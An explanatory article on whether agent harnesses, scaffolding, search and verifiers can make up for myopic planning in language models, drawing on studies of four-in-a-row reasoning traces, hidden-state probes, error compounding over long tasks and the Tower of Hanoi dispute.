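# Can Harnesses and Scaffolding Compensate for a Language Model's Myopic Planning?

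## Models, harnesses and the disputed claim

Large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, now work on tasks that take dozens or hundreds of steps, such as repairing software or playing an unfamiliar game. An early step can rule out, or make possible, things that come much later. Planning means taking these later effects into account when choosing the early step. In myopic planning, the model instead picks the step that looks best at the moment, which causes problems many steps later. The model works on these tasks through software that feeds it text, carries out its instructions and calls it again. Engineers can make that software do much more, but researchers disagree about whether it can make up for myopic planning.

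### From text to action

A language model takes in text and produces text that continues it. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes it as "a machine for continuing text". Its output on each call depends on its context window, the limited stretch of text that it can process at once. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) points out that a model by itself has no memory between calls and no loop. It answers one prompt and stops. It can write a request to run tests, but it can't run them itself.

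Much of what looks like deliberation happens in a chain of thought, which the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines as a process in which an AI system generates intermediate steps or explanations while solving a problem. These steps are more text from the same model, and each joins the context for the next, so they can change the answer. A model may well write something like "if I take the left path now, I will need the key later". Developers have optimized some models to produce such traces and to check themselves more, and Raschka calls these "reasoning models" in *Components of A Coding Agent*.

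A model produces text, and a program has to call it in a loop to turn that text into action. *What is an AI agent harness?*, a guide by the consultancy Thoughtworks, gives the example of a failing software test. The program sends the model the goal and a list of available commands. The model returns a request to read a file, and the program reads the file and adds its contents to the context. The model then returns an edit. The program applies it, runs the test and adds the result, another failure, to the context. The model returns a different edit, the test passes, and the program stops calling the model. This whole arrangement is an agent. *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, a survey of agent design by Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), describes an agent as a model paired with a harness.

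The harness is the software around the model, though definitions differ in detail. *What makes a harness a harness* (de Macedo, 2026) defines it as a system with four things: a loop of reasoning, action and observation; an interface through which the model can observe and change its environment; active management of what enters and leaves the context; and at least one control, such as a limit or a check, that works whether or not the model follows instructions. *MedicalHarness* (2026), which compares harnesses on medical tasks, defines a harness as the software that determines what the model sees, how its actions take effect and when the episode ends. Some engineers use "scaffold" for the instructions and tool descriptions and "harness" for the loop that runs them. In the broad usage, which Hugging Face also records, "harness" means everything except the model, and "scaffold", "scaffolding"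 and "wrapper" are synonyms for it.

The parts that bear on planning are these:

- Context and memory. The harness selects the text for each call, shortens it when it grows too long, and stores notes outside the model for later use.
- Tools, which let the model's text have effects: running code, searching the web, editing a file.
- Retries, in which the harness runs the same model again on the same task or step, with or without a message about what went wrong.
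- Verifiers, which judge whether a step or a finished result is correct. A verifier may be a test suite, a second model or a person.
- Search. The harness collects several candidate actions, simulates what would follow from each, and keeps the one with the best outcome.
- Supplied plans, which a person or another program writes and the model carries out.

A harness can meet all four of de Macedo's conditions without any search or supplied plan. *Beyond the Model* (2026), a study of harnesses for software engineering, lists planning as a component, but this ranges from explicit plans and repeated replanning to lightweight selection of the next action. In the lightest case, the harness keeps records, executes and checks, but the next step still comes from a single call to the model.

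### A two-step example

The vocabulary for choices over time comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns from rewards. A state is the situation at a given moment, which for a coding agent means the current files and the record of what has happened so far. An action takes the agent from one state to another. A reward is the score for a single step, and the return is the sum of the rewards over the whole run. The planning horizon is how far ahead, in steps, consequences still influence the agent's current choice of action. It differs from the length of the task, because an agent with a horizon of one step can finish a thousand-step task if the best-looking step is always the right one.

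Suppose a task has two steps, and the agent can start with A or B. A gives a reward of 5 and leads to a state where the only remaining move gives no reward. B gives a reward of 1 and leads to a state where the only remaining move gives a reward of 10.

| First action | Reward now | Reward at the second step | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| B | 1 | 10 | 11 |

A greedy chooser takes the action with the highest score at the present step. It compares 5 with 1, takes A and ends with 5. A chooser with two-step lookahead simulates the second step before it commits to the first. It credits the later reward to the earlier action that leads there (value backup), compares 5 + 0 with 1 + 10, takes B and ends with 11. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "myopic traps" for actions like A, which have the best local score but lead to a bad outcome.

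If the greedy chooser runs a hundred times, it picks A every time, because the state and scores stay the same and 5 still exceeds 1. A real language model usually samples its output with some randomness, so a hundred real runs might include a few Bs. But those only help if a verifier compares the finished runs and prefers 11 to 5. The verifier sees the end of the task, so it has the two-step horizon that the chooser lacks.

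Lookahead can also fail. If B's 10 arrives at the third step instead of the second, two-step lookahead compares 5 with 1 and chooses A. Lookahead needs a correct forecast as well, since a chooser that wrongly expects B to lead to nothing gains nothing by simulating it.

Greedy choice need not be short-sighted. If training had produced a model that scores A at 5 and B at 11 from the outset, choosing the higher score would be right without any simulation. So whether a model is myopic depends on what its scores reflect, and the chain of thought is a poor guide to that. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) studied models playing a four-in-a-row board game. Their written reasoning reached positions deep in the game, but a rule that does not use those positions best explained their moves.

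### Three strengths of the claim

The claim that harnesses cannot repair myopic planning comes in three strengths, and they need different evidence.

At its weakest, the claim is only that retries do not lengthen the planning horizon, because each retry chooses by the same rule. Wang and colleagues extend this to self-reflection, in which a model criticizes its own earlier attempt. They argue that such techniques can reduce local errors, but that the model still selects actions on local signals without explicitly evaluating outcomes. A note such as "A ended with 5, and 11 was possible" changes the text the model works from and may well change its choice, but whoever wrote the note had to know that 11 was possible.

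A much bolder version of the claim is that no harness lengthens the horizon. The A/B example already refutes this as a statement about whole systems, because a harness can take the same step-by-step scores, simulate one step further, add up the scores and pick B. Wang and colleagues did something close to this with real models. With their search procedure, FLARE, LLaMA-8B frequently outperformed the much larger GPT-4o using step-by-step reasoning. They studied deterministic environments with explicit rules for getting from one state to the next, which is a serious restriction, but a claim about every harness is false even if harnesses lengthen the horizon only in such environments.

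The remaining version of the claim, and the one most worth arguing about, is that a harness can raise the system's score, but the planning is then not the model's. *When Agents Fail* (2026), which tries to apportion failures between model and harness, allows for this, noting that a harness with extensive task-specific support may improve performance by contributing part of the task-solving. It is difficult to say which part. In a search harness, the surrounding program may decide which branches to simulate and add up the results, while the model predicts where each action leads. Without either contribution, the system goes back to picking A. An observer can't tell from the score alone whether the harness might be eliciting an ability the model already had or substituting another component for an ability the model lacks.

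ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes a case that is hard to divide cleanly between model and harness. ARC-AGI-3 is ARC Prize's benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. In one set-up, ARC Prize gave OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra a sandbox for running code, and the model wrote its own board parsers, search algorithms and planners for each game. The lookahead ran outside the model, in ordinary code that the model had written. ARC Prize treats the result as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

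### The main positions

Wang and colleagues hold that a system that picks each step by a local score will not produce coherent long plans, even if prompting, wider search or reinforcement learning improves its local reasoning. They call this limit structural, but also hold that explicit lookahead repairs it. These claims are compatible because they use "structural" to describe step-by-step choice, which leaves open what a language model can do inside a different procedure.

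Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that the harness often affects scores more than the model does. They limit this claim to long tasks and to leading models of comparable ability. The claim covers score changes from any cause, so it could be entirely correct even if no harness improved a model's planning.

Others expect training to absorb the harness. Guo and colleagues describe how developers increasingly train planning, tool use, verification and recovery into the model's parameters, although they think this changes the harness's share of the work and does not eliminate it. An engineer at Anthropic describes how a harness for building complete applications changed as models improved. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier version of the harness needed context resets, which wipe the context and give a fresh agent a summary of the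 work. Claude Opus 4.5 made the resets unnecessary, and with Opus 4.6 the engineer also stopped dividing the work into short sprints. The planner stayed, because without it the model started building straight from the raw prompt and produced an application with fewer features. This is one developer's judgement on a handful of builds, but it suggests that better models replace only some parts of a harness. Zhang and colleagues, who doubt that better models will manage their own control loops, say that the makers of Claude Code redesigned harness components as capability grew and did not remove them. The Anthropic engineer did remove some components, but concludes that the range of useful harnesses changes as models improve and does not shrink.

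### Why the answer matters

Testing a model on a long task requires a harness, so a weakness that appears in the test may disappear when the same model is given a better one. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) gives an example. With the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the benchmark's public games. That harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, so the model had to work out the game again at each move. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used summaries instead of deleting old messages, the same model scored 38.3% and produced about a sixth as much output text. Someone watching the original runs could easily have attributed the aimless play to bad planning.

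OpenAI has an obvious interest in the higher number, but ARC Prize later measured a similar gap. GPT-6 Astra's best score on the benchmark's semi-private games was 62.7% with a harness in which the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep, and 99.9% with one that preserves its reasoning state and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize now reports both figures, because the plainer harness allows a like-for-like comparison between companies' models and the richer one shows what a model can do with the features its developer designed for it. OpenAI's two settings and ARC Prize's richer harness preserved the model's record of its own work, but did not add search or supply a plan. The results therefore show that a low score can come from the harness, but not whether a harness can lengthen a planning horizon.

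The question also matters to people who assess the dangers of AI systems. AISafety.info, a site that publishes introductions to AI safety, argues that evaluators should put dedicated effort into scaffolding a model before its release, because users will certainly do so afterwards and because prompts alone are a weak way to bring out latent abilities. Anyone who considers a model safe because it cannot plan far ahead is assuming that no later harness will make up for that weakness, and a test with one harness checks this only for that harness.

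## What short-sighted planning looks like inside a model

The greedy chooser in the A/B example follows a short-sighted rule. Researchers can't see such a rule in a language model, so they have to infer how far ahead it plans from its actions, its written reasoning or the numbers inside it. These can lead to different conclusions, but papers use "myopic" whichever kind of evidence they rely on.

### Three meanings of "myopic"

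A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To produce each token it computes hidden states, long lists of numbers, at every layer of its network. A paper that calls a model myopic may mean any of the following:

- Hidden-state myopia: the hidden states hold little information about what the model will write or do later.
- Unused lookahead: the model writes out what would follow from an action, but this writing has no effect on the action it takes.
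- Behavioural myopia: the model takes actions that pay off now and cost more later.

Behavioural myopia is the kind that causes lost games and broken software. Hidden-state myopia and unused lookahead matter here because they might explain it, and the fix depends on the cause. A harness has to supply information about later consequences if the model has none, but if the model has that information and doesn't act on it, eliciting it may be enough.

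A bad choice can have several causes even before anyone looks inside the model. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, separate some of them for models that play cooperation games. Their agent may give later outcomes less weight, through a discount factor δ between 0 and 1:

Q(s, a) = E[ΔU(s, s′) + δ·V(s′)]

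Here Q is the value of action a in state s, E is an average over possible outcomes, ΔU is the immediate change in utility, and V(s′) is the value of the best action in the next state. A separate parameter, ω, is the probability that the agent looks only one step ahead on a given decision. In the A/B example, A is worth 5 and B is worth 1 + 10δ, so an agent with δ below 0.4 takes A every time. An agent with δ = 1 and ω = 0.3 takes A in about 30% of runs and B in the rest. Extra runs and a verifier would help the second agent but not the first. Abels and colleagues estimate these parameters together with the agent's preferences, because an agent that takes A may not value what B leads to.

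Missing information can also look like short-sightedness. *STOCKTAKE* (2026), a test for agents on long decision tasks, compares each agent with a program that receives the same observations and draws the statistically correct conclusions from them. If an agent does worse than this program, missing information can't be the reason. In *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (2026), agents' observations fully determine the state when they act in isolation. An agent can eat at any of 20 steps, and receives a delayed reward of 2 only if it waits until the end.

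### Written lookahead in four-in-a-row

The most detailed evidence of unused lookahead is in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, by Chen, Li and colleagues. The researchers had models play a version of four-in-a-row in which two players take turns placing pieces on any empty cell of a 4-by-9 board, and the first to line up four wins. They avoided chess and Go because those games are so common in training data that a model might play them from memory. Each pair of the 27 models played four games, for a total of 1,404. Makers of proprietary models release only summaries of the reasoning, so the analysis covers the 14 models with complete traces, which produced 9,696 traces in 1,092 games.

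GPT-5 read each trace and turned it into a search tree. The current board is the root, each move the model considers is a node at depth 1, each opponent reply it considers is a node at depth 2, and so on. A sentence like "if I play here, they must block there or there" becomes one node with two children. To check the method, a person converted 140 traces into trees by hand. GPT-5's trees had a similarity of 0.956 to these, where 1 means identical. The whole tree matched exactly in 75% of cases, and the typical mismatch was a single node. GPT-5 missed deep nodes more often than shallow ones, but it also added spurious ones at about the same rate, so its trees were not systematically too shallow.

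The models' search trees were shallow, with an average maximum depth of 1.78 plies (a ply is one move by one player). Averages for individual models ranged from 1.00 to 3.48. An earlier study of people playing the same game estimated human depth at 4 to 6 plies, but the comparison is loose because that study had to infer people's search trees from their moves.

Models that wrote larger trees won more often. When Chen and colleagues separated breadth (the number of first moves considered) from depth, only breadth predicted the win rate (p = 0.0025, compared with p = 0.82 for depth). The study included too few models to show that depth is useless, and hardly any of them searched deeply.

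To find out whether the trees influenced the moves, the researchers tried to predict each move from its tree. They scored board positions with a heuristic, h(s), a weighted sum that counts each side's unblocked twos, threes and fours and how close its pieces are to the centre. A further weight lets a threat count for more or less depending on whose turn it is. They then compared four rules for turning these scores into a value, V, for each candidate move:

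| Rule | Value of a position |
|---|---|
| Full-tree | V(s) = h(s) at the end of a branch. Elsewhere, V(s) = max V(s′) on the model's turn and min V(s′) on the opponent's |
| Myopic | V(s) = h(s) for the position right after each candidate move, with nothing deeper |
| Discount | V(s) = h(s) at the end of a branch. Elsewhere, V(s) = (1 − γ)·h(s) + γ·max V(s′) on the model's turn, with min in place of max on the opponent's |
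| No-tree | V(s) = h(s) for the position after every legal move, including moves the trace never mentions |

Here s′ stands for the positions one ply later. Under each rule, the probability of a move is exp(V) for that move divided by the sum of exp(V) over all candidates, so moves with higher values are more likely. The discount rule becomes the myopic rule when γ is 0 and the full-tree rule when γ is 1.

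Suppose a trace includes moves X and Y. The board scores 3 after X, but a reply later in the trace lowers the score to −10. The board scores 1 after Y, and the expected reply lowers it to 0. The full-tree rule compares −10 with 0 and favours Y. The myopic rule compares 3 with 1 and favours X. The discount rule switches from X to Y once γ passes 1/6.

The myopic rule predicted moves better than the full-tree rule for all 13 models with enough data. Only the myopic rule predicted the move correctly on 1,236 turns, and only the full-tree rule did on 512. The best-fitting γ was close to zero for every model. In the earlier study of people, the rule with tree search had fit better. Although the myopic rule fits the models better overall, some of their moves on those 512 turns may well have depended on deeper lookahead.

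A poor heuristic could produce the same pattern, because it would score deep positions inaccurately and make them seem useless. Chen and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with 14 generic counts of pieces instead of the hand-picked patterns. The myopic rule still fitted better for all 13 models, but γ was no longer zero for three of them (0.21 and 0.44 for GPT-OSS-120B at high and medium reasoning effort, and 0.23 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking). At any of these values, the discount rule would favour Y in the example above. So the claim that models give deeper positions no weight depends somewhat on the heuristic.

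"Myopic" is also a slightly misleading name for the winning rule. The board right after a model's move shows whether the opponent has three in a row with a free end, so a player can block a loss that is one move away without simulating it. Models that gave more weight to the opponent's threats won more games. A good enough h(s) partly replaces lookahead, just as a model that scored B at 11 from the outset would choose correctly in the A/B example.

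### Removing the lookahead

The fitted rules show a correlation between trees and moves. To test whether the link is causal, the researchers cut passages out of the traces of three models, gave each model its edited trace and had it choose a move again. They always removed the paragraphs that announced the final decision, so the model could not repeat it.

| What the researchers removed besides the final decision | Share of moves that changed, by model |
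|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0% to 2.1% |
| The whole branch for the chosen move | 32.0%, 38.8%, 60.2% |
| The largest branch for another move | 1.2%, 0.0%, 0.4% |
| The chosen branch, except its depth-1 paragraphs | 4.1%, 2.5%, 4.5% |
| The chosen branch, except its depth-1 and depth-2 paragraphs | 3.7%, 2.1%, 2.4% |

Removing the chosen branch from the written reasoning changed up to 60% of moves, so the reasoning matters. But adding back the paragraphs that discuss only the candidate move restored almost all the original choices. Adding back paragraphs about the opponent's replies made next to no difference. The model had to answer within 64 tokens, with its reasoning closed, so it had no room to rewrite the missing lookahead.

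*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) found that in decision-making tasks, artificial changes to a chain of thought had small and unstable effects compared with letting the model rewrite the rest itself, which is a reason for caution about such edits. But this can't fully explain the results here, because the same editing method produced large effects when it removed a whole branch.

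A more serious problem is that a depth-1 paragraph may contain the result of deeper search. A model might work through an opponent's reply, find it harmless and then write "this move looks strong". Because that verdict mentions only the candidate move, the procedure could restore it without the analysis behind it. The experiment therefore shows that the deep passages aren't needed once the rest of the branch is in place, but not that they never influenced the choice. The fitted rules partly address this problem, because if the verdict came from deep search, the full-tree rule should have been the better predictor. Together, the two analyses are good evidence that these models chose mostly by shallow evaluation in this game.

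### How far ahead the hidden states reach

Even if a model doesn't use its written lookahead, its hidden states might contain a plan. Researchers usually look for one with a probe, a small program trained to predict something from a hidden state.

Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, built a probe called Tele-Lens. At each point in a chain of thought it tries to predict the next few tokens, the total length of the reasoning or the final answer. For tokens, the prediction is

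P = Softmax(GeLU((H + E(δ))·A)·B·L)

where H is the hidden state, E(δ) encodes how many tokens ahead to predict (this δ is a distance, not a discount), A and B are the matrices that the researchers train, and L is the model's own output layer, which they leave unchanged. GeLU is a standard non-linear function, and Softmax turns scores into probabilities. They applied the probe on 12 tasks to Qwen3-32B and to a smaller Qwen2.5-7B model that they had trained on those tasks.

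In the parity task, a model must determine whether a certain digit appears an even or odd number of times in a sequence. It goes through the digits one by one in its written reasoning. With one digit left to count, the probe assigned the right answer a probability of 0.51, about chance, for both the smaller model and Qwen3-32B. After the last digit, the probability was 0.97 for the smaller model and 0.94 for Qwen3-32B. In a task about whether two points lie on the same loop, the answer also became readable only once the model had traced a complete path or loop.

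On easier multiple-choice questions of common sense and general knowledge, by contrast, the first few hidden states already hinted at the answer. The hint was less accurate, however, than the answer the model gave when told to respond without any reasoning, so Xu and colleagues interpret it as a vague impression, not the outcome of a plan. The probe's predictions of upcoming tokens also quickly lost accuracy. For the smaller model, the right token was among the probe's top five predictions more than half the time for the next two tokens, and accuracy declined after that. It declined more slowly on tasks like parity, where the reasoning follows a fixed pattern.

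The parity result is strong evidence of hidden-state myopia but very little evidence about planning in the sense of the A/B example. Counting one digit at a time is the right way to solve the problem, and a person who does it doesn't know the answer before the last digit either. No early step in the task looks good and turns out badly. The smaller model had a very short horizon in its hidden states but the best results of the models tested on the three tasks of this step-by-step kind, so hidden-state myopia can exist without behavioural myopia.

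Tele-Lens also reads one position in the text at a time, whereas a model draws on all earlier positions when it writes the next token. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, looked at the hidden states of the whole prompt together. They compressed these into a short code, Z_A, compressed the hidden state behind a later token into another code, Z_B, and measured the mutual information between them:

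I(Z_A; Z_B) = Σ p(z_a, z_b)·log[p(z_a, z_b) / (p(z_a)·p(z_b))]

The sum runs over all pairs of codes. It is zero if the two codes are independent and grows as they become more informative about each other. The researchers avoided probes because a powerful enough probe may learn to compute an answer that the model never computed. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) likewise warns that flexible probes can score well by memorizing labels.

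They trained small models, the size of the smallest GPT-3, on different kinds of text. On an artificial grammar, where most of the rules are local, the information about a token ten places ahead was only about a fifth of the information about the next one. On path-finding, the model received a list of connections between numbered points and had to write a route from a fixed start to a fixed goal. Here the information did not steadily fade. On short routes, the hidden states of the prompt contained more information about the second intermediate point than about the first, as though the model had worked backwards from the goal. (The connections also leave less uncertainty about the point next to the goal, which may be part of the reason.)

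The hidden states also held information about routes the model did not take. Each problem had two correct routes and a decoy. On short routes, the hidden states of a model with standard training held 7.6 times as much information about the unused correct route as about the decoy. On long routes, the ratio was 1.45, and the model found a correct route 60% of the time. Training the model to predict several tokens at once raised accuracy on long routes to 85% and the ratio to 1.82, although it made no consistent difference across all the tasks.

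These results count against the idea that predicting the next token always produces a model that looks only one token ahead. But they come from small models trained specifically to find paths. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues also say mutual information is useful for comparisons within a task, not as an absolute measure of planning. Nor can it show that the model uses the information.

A model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 has predictable future tokens without planning anything. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) therefore uses a stricter definition, under which a model plans only if a hidden representation of a later word causes it both to write that word and to choose earlier words that lead up to it. For example, in "Someone who handles financial records is an accountant", the model has to write "an" before "accountant". Removing the "accountant" features from Qwen-3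 models made "an" less likely, and amplifying them made it more likely.

Qwen-3 models of up to 14 billion parameters did much less to prepare for a later word when they had to plan over a whole line of verse. When the researchers changed the rhyme sound that the larger models had stored at the end of a couplet's first line, those models often ended the second line with the new rhyme. But the words leading up to it did not make the new rhyme easier to reach. The models could therefore aim at a later word without doing much to prepare for it. The results in *What's the plan?* (2026) are more positive, with evidence of hidden planning for rhymes and answers in 23 models of up to 32 billion parameters.

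### When foresight doesn't reach the action

*Represented but Not Used* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct evidence that the three kinds of myopia can occur separately. Three models, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-32B and GPT-OSS-20B, had to find their way across a 5 × 5 grid while seeing only the neighbouring cells. They often went back and forth between the same cells, even after they had seen the obstacle in their way. A linear probe, which can only take a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state, estimated how far from the goal each possible move would leave the model on the map seen so far.

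On 34% to 58% of the grid positions, depending on the model, the probe ranked the best move first while the model chose a worse one. The reverse happened on less than 2%. The probe was also tested in a simulated web shop, where the value of clicking on a product was estimated by letting the model continue 40 times from that point. There, the probe was right and the model wrong in 40% to 44% of cases, and the reverse was true in 8% to 13%. The models behave myopically even though their hidden states contain information about what comes later.

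The objection to probes also applies here. The map is easy to read from the hidden states, so a probe trained on the correct distances might work out distances that the model hadn't. The researchers therefore also edited the hidden states. Pushing them in the direction that the probe used had small and inconsistent effects on the model's choices. Pushing them along the changes that normally accompany a difference in value worked better, and this kind of editing raised the 32B model's average reward in the web shop from 0.358 to 0.452. This makes it more plausible that the model had usable information that it wasn't using. A harness that only exchanges text with the model cannot make these edits.

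The same gap can appear between what a model writes and what it does. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) tested models on choosing between options with unknown rewards, where trying an unfamiliar option may mean a lower reward now but higher rewards later. In 89% of cases, the model's written calculation identified the option that a standard exploration formula recommends, but the model often didn't choose it.

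A model can also have foresight without written reasoning. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) examined a network that picks chess moves directly. In one position, the network sacrificed a knight to force checkmate on the following move, and features representing the rook's later attack were already active when it chose the sacrifice. The depth of a written trace is therefore poor evidence of whether a model has foresight.

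### Why a model might not use its own lookahead

Chen and colleagues suggest three explanations for what they saw, and more than one may be true.

One possible explanation is that the models can't carry out the procedure. To use a search tree, a model has to track which position belongs to which branch, compare the outcomes and use the best one to choose the first move, while the relevant information is scattered over thousands of tokens. *LinTree* (Kang, Teh and Lee, 2026) points out that a model writing out a search can in principle take the whole search history into account. So the model has access to the information but may lack a reliable way to combine it. A later section discusses whether the architecture itself sets a limit.

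The models may instead have learned different rules, such as dealing with the most obvious threat. This fits the finding that models did better when they gave more weight to the opponent's threats. It also fits *The Weight of Silence* (2026), which found that a language model playing chess falls back on memorized justifications. On two unrelated boards, the model wrongly announced checkmate in the same words, changing only the piece and the square.

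The most favourable explanation is that the models are right to ignore deep lookahead when it is unreliable. Suppose a model gets the board right 80% of the time for each ply it simulates (an invented figure). After four plies, the simulated board is right only about 41% of the time, and a model that let it overrule a decent first impression would often be acting on a position that can't occur. A low γ would then be the right response to the model's errors, and teaching the model to trust its deep lookahead would make it play worse.

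Chen and colleagues do not report how accurate the simulated boards were, so this explanation is untested. A harness could test it by giving the model the correct board after every simulated move. If the models had been discounting unreliable forecasts, and could tell that the new ones were reliable, their choices should reflect deeper positions. If they were unable to carry values back up the tree, correct boards alone would not help, and some other component would have to compare the positions. Wang and colleagues' experiments with myopic traps are relevant because they provide the consequences of each action in advance.

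The four-in-a-row study covers one small game, and its causal test covers only three models. It leaves out the reasoning of GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and the other proprietary models in the tournament, and all 27 models date from 2025 or earlier. There seems to be no independent replication or published reply yet. The research on chess, grids and web shops supports the broader point that models can have or write down information about the future without acting on it, but none of it repeats the comparison between shallow and deep search trees. Newer models, whose training has put more weight on long tasks, might well have a different γ.

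## Long tasks that fail for reasons other than planning

An agent can choose every step with the whole task in mind and still fail because it makes an arithmetic mistake or loses track of its instructions. Longer tasks offer more chances for such mistakes, so failure on a long task is weak evidence of short-sighted planning. A harness can fix many of these mistakes more easily than it can fix bad planning, so it can raise scores on long tasks without improving the planning.

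### Five ways to fail

Most of the examples below come from *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), which collects agents' failures on websites, in operating systems, in databases and with robot arms.

| What goes wrong | Example | What a harness can do |
|---|---|---|
| Myopic planning | During a database migration, the agent deletes the backup before the data transfer is complete. The migration then fails, and there is no way back | Search ahead, or supply a plan |
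| Execution error | The plan is to add 37 to a total, and the agent adds 73 | Check each step, take a vote, or do the sum in ordinary code |
| Lost state | The system refuses a command, but the agent carries on as if the command had worked | Read back the real state after every action |
| Overflowing context | The harness cuts old messages to save space, including the notice about who owns which files | Keep notes outside the model, or write better summaries |
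| Drifting goal | The agent filters for new products but, many pages later, puts a refurbished one in the basket, although the instruction is still in its context | Repeat the goal on every call, or check the basket before paying |

A single action is rarely enough to tell which of these happened. The agent that deleted the backup may have thought the transfer was complete, which would be lost state, or it may have meant to delete a different file. The action is myopic only if the agent understood the situation correctly, still had the right goal, and did what it meant to do.

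### How small errors add up

Let p be the probability that an agent carries out a step correctly. If p stays constant, errors on different steps are independent and any error ruins the task, the agent completes n steps with probability pⁿ. At p = 0.99, it completes a 100-step task in only 37% of runs. To find the length that it completes with probability s, set pⁿ equal to s and take logarithms:

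n = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Step accuracy p | Steps completed with probability 0.5 | Steps completed with probability 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 | 2 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 22 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 223 |
| 0.9999 | 6,931 | 2,231 |

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) draws an optimistic conclusion from this formula. Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% looks like a small gain on a single-step test, but it makes the achievable task ten times as long. The AI researcher Yann LeCun had made similar assumptions in a 2023 talk, which included a slide called "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". He and the paper use the same formula but differ over how high p can rise.

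The assumption that any error ruins the task is often too strict. A coding agent can run the tests, notice that something broke and undo the change, so the formula underestimates the length of task it can complete.

A harness can also lower the error rate by asking for the same step several times. Suppose the model gets a step wrong 1% of the time, and the harness takes the majority of three independent answers. The vote can only go wrong if at least two of the answers are wrong, which happens with probability

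3 · 0.01² · 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

So voting cuts the error rate from 1% to about 0.03% in the worst case, where any two wrong answers agree. At that rate, the agent has an even chance of completing about 2,300 steps instead of 69.

That figure depends heavily on the errors being independent. Suppose half the model's errors come from particular steps that it gets wrong in the same way every time. Voting can't correct those, so the error rate falls only to just above 0.5%, and the agent has an even chance of completing only about 136 steps. If all the errors are like this, the rate stays at 1% and the extra answers don't help. Myopic choices can easily be errors of this type. The greedy chooser in the A/B example picks A all three times, so A wins the vote.

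### When there is nothing to plan

Sinha and colleagues designed a task that removes the need to plan. The model sees a dictionary that assigns five-letter words values between −99 and 99. On each turn it receives one or more of these words, looks up their values and adds them to a running total. The dictionary contains all the knowledge the model needs, and the words serve as the plan, so no step can look good now and turn out badly later.

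The researchers first gave several sizes of Qwen3 and Gemma3 one word per turn and had them answer without written reasoning. All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half its runs. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would have taken 69 turns to reach that point. Larger models in each family lasted much longer before making mistakes, even though most of the smaller ones could already do a single step. Size therefore improved reliability on a task that didn't require extra knowledge or a search for a plan.

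Accuracy fell over successive turns, so the formula overestimated success by holding p constant. Two possible causes were the growing context and the model's own mistakes within it. To separate these, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones and varied how many were wrong. With a fully correct history, very large models such as Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were still almost perfect at turn 100. The more wrong answers the history contained, the more mistakes these models made. The researchers call this self-conditioning. They suggest that it happens because training teaches a model to produce a likely continuation of its context, and a series of errors is likely to be followed by another error.

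Larger models were no less prone to self-conditioning, but thinking removed it in the Qwen3 models. With thinking enabled, they were equally accurate at turn 100 whether the earlier answers were right or wrong, and their reasoning traces did not refer back to those answers.

Changes to the harness had mixed results. Showing the model only the most recent turns helped it stay accurate for longer, because it saw fewer of its old mistakes. This works for a running total because the latest total contains all the relevant information, but in another task it could remove an early message that the agent needs. Telling models to recheck their earlier total helped Gemma3 at first, but the checks filled the context sooner and accuracy then collapsed. The Qwen3 thinking models hardly improved, and sometimes made new arithmetic errors while checking.

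Thinking also greatly increased how many words a model could add up in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2 could not get past six. DeepSeek-R1, the thinking version of DeepSeek-V3, managed over 100. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Grok 4 reached 384, Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and the task is artificial. Sinha and colleagues regard success on it as necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks. The study does establish that models can fail early and often on a long task that involves no planning.

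### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

The same issue is central to an argument about the Tower of Hanoi, a children's puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the stack from the first peg to the third, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With D disks, the shortest solution takes 2ᴰ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves.

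In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), researchers at Apple gave this puzzle and others to reasoning models. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) reports that the models usually succeeded with up to five or six disks, and beyond that their success rate plummeted to zero. The Apple researchers took this as evidence that the models' reasoning has a basic limit.

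But compounding alone would produce a steep fall. If a model makes each move correctly 99% of the time and can't take a move back, its success rate should look like this:

| Disks | Moves | Success rate at p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% |
| 6 | 63 | 53% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% |

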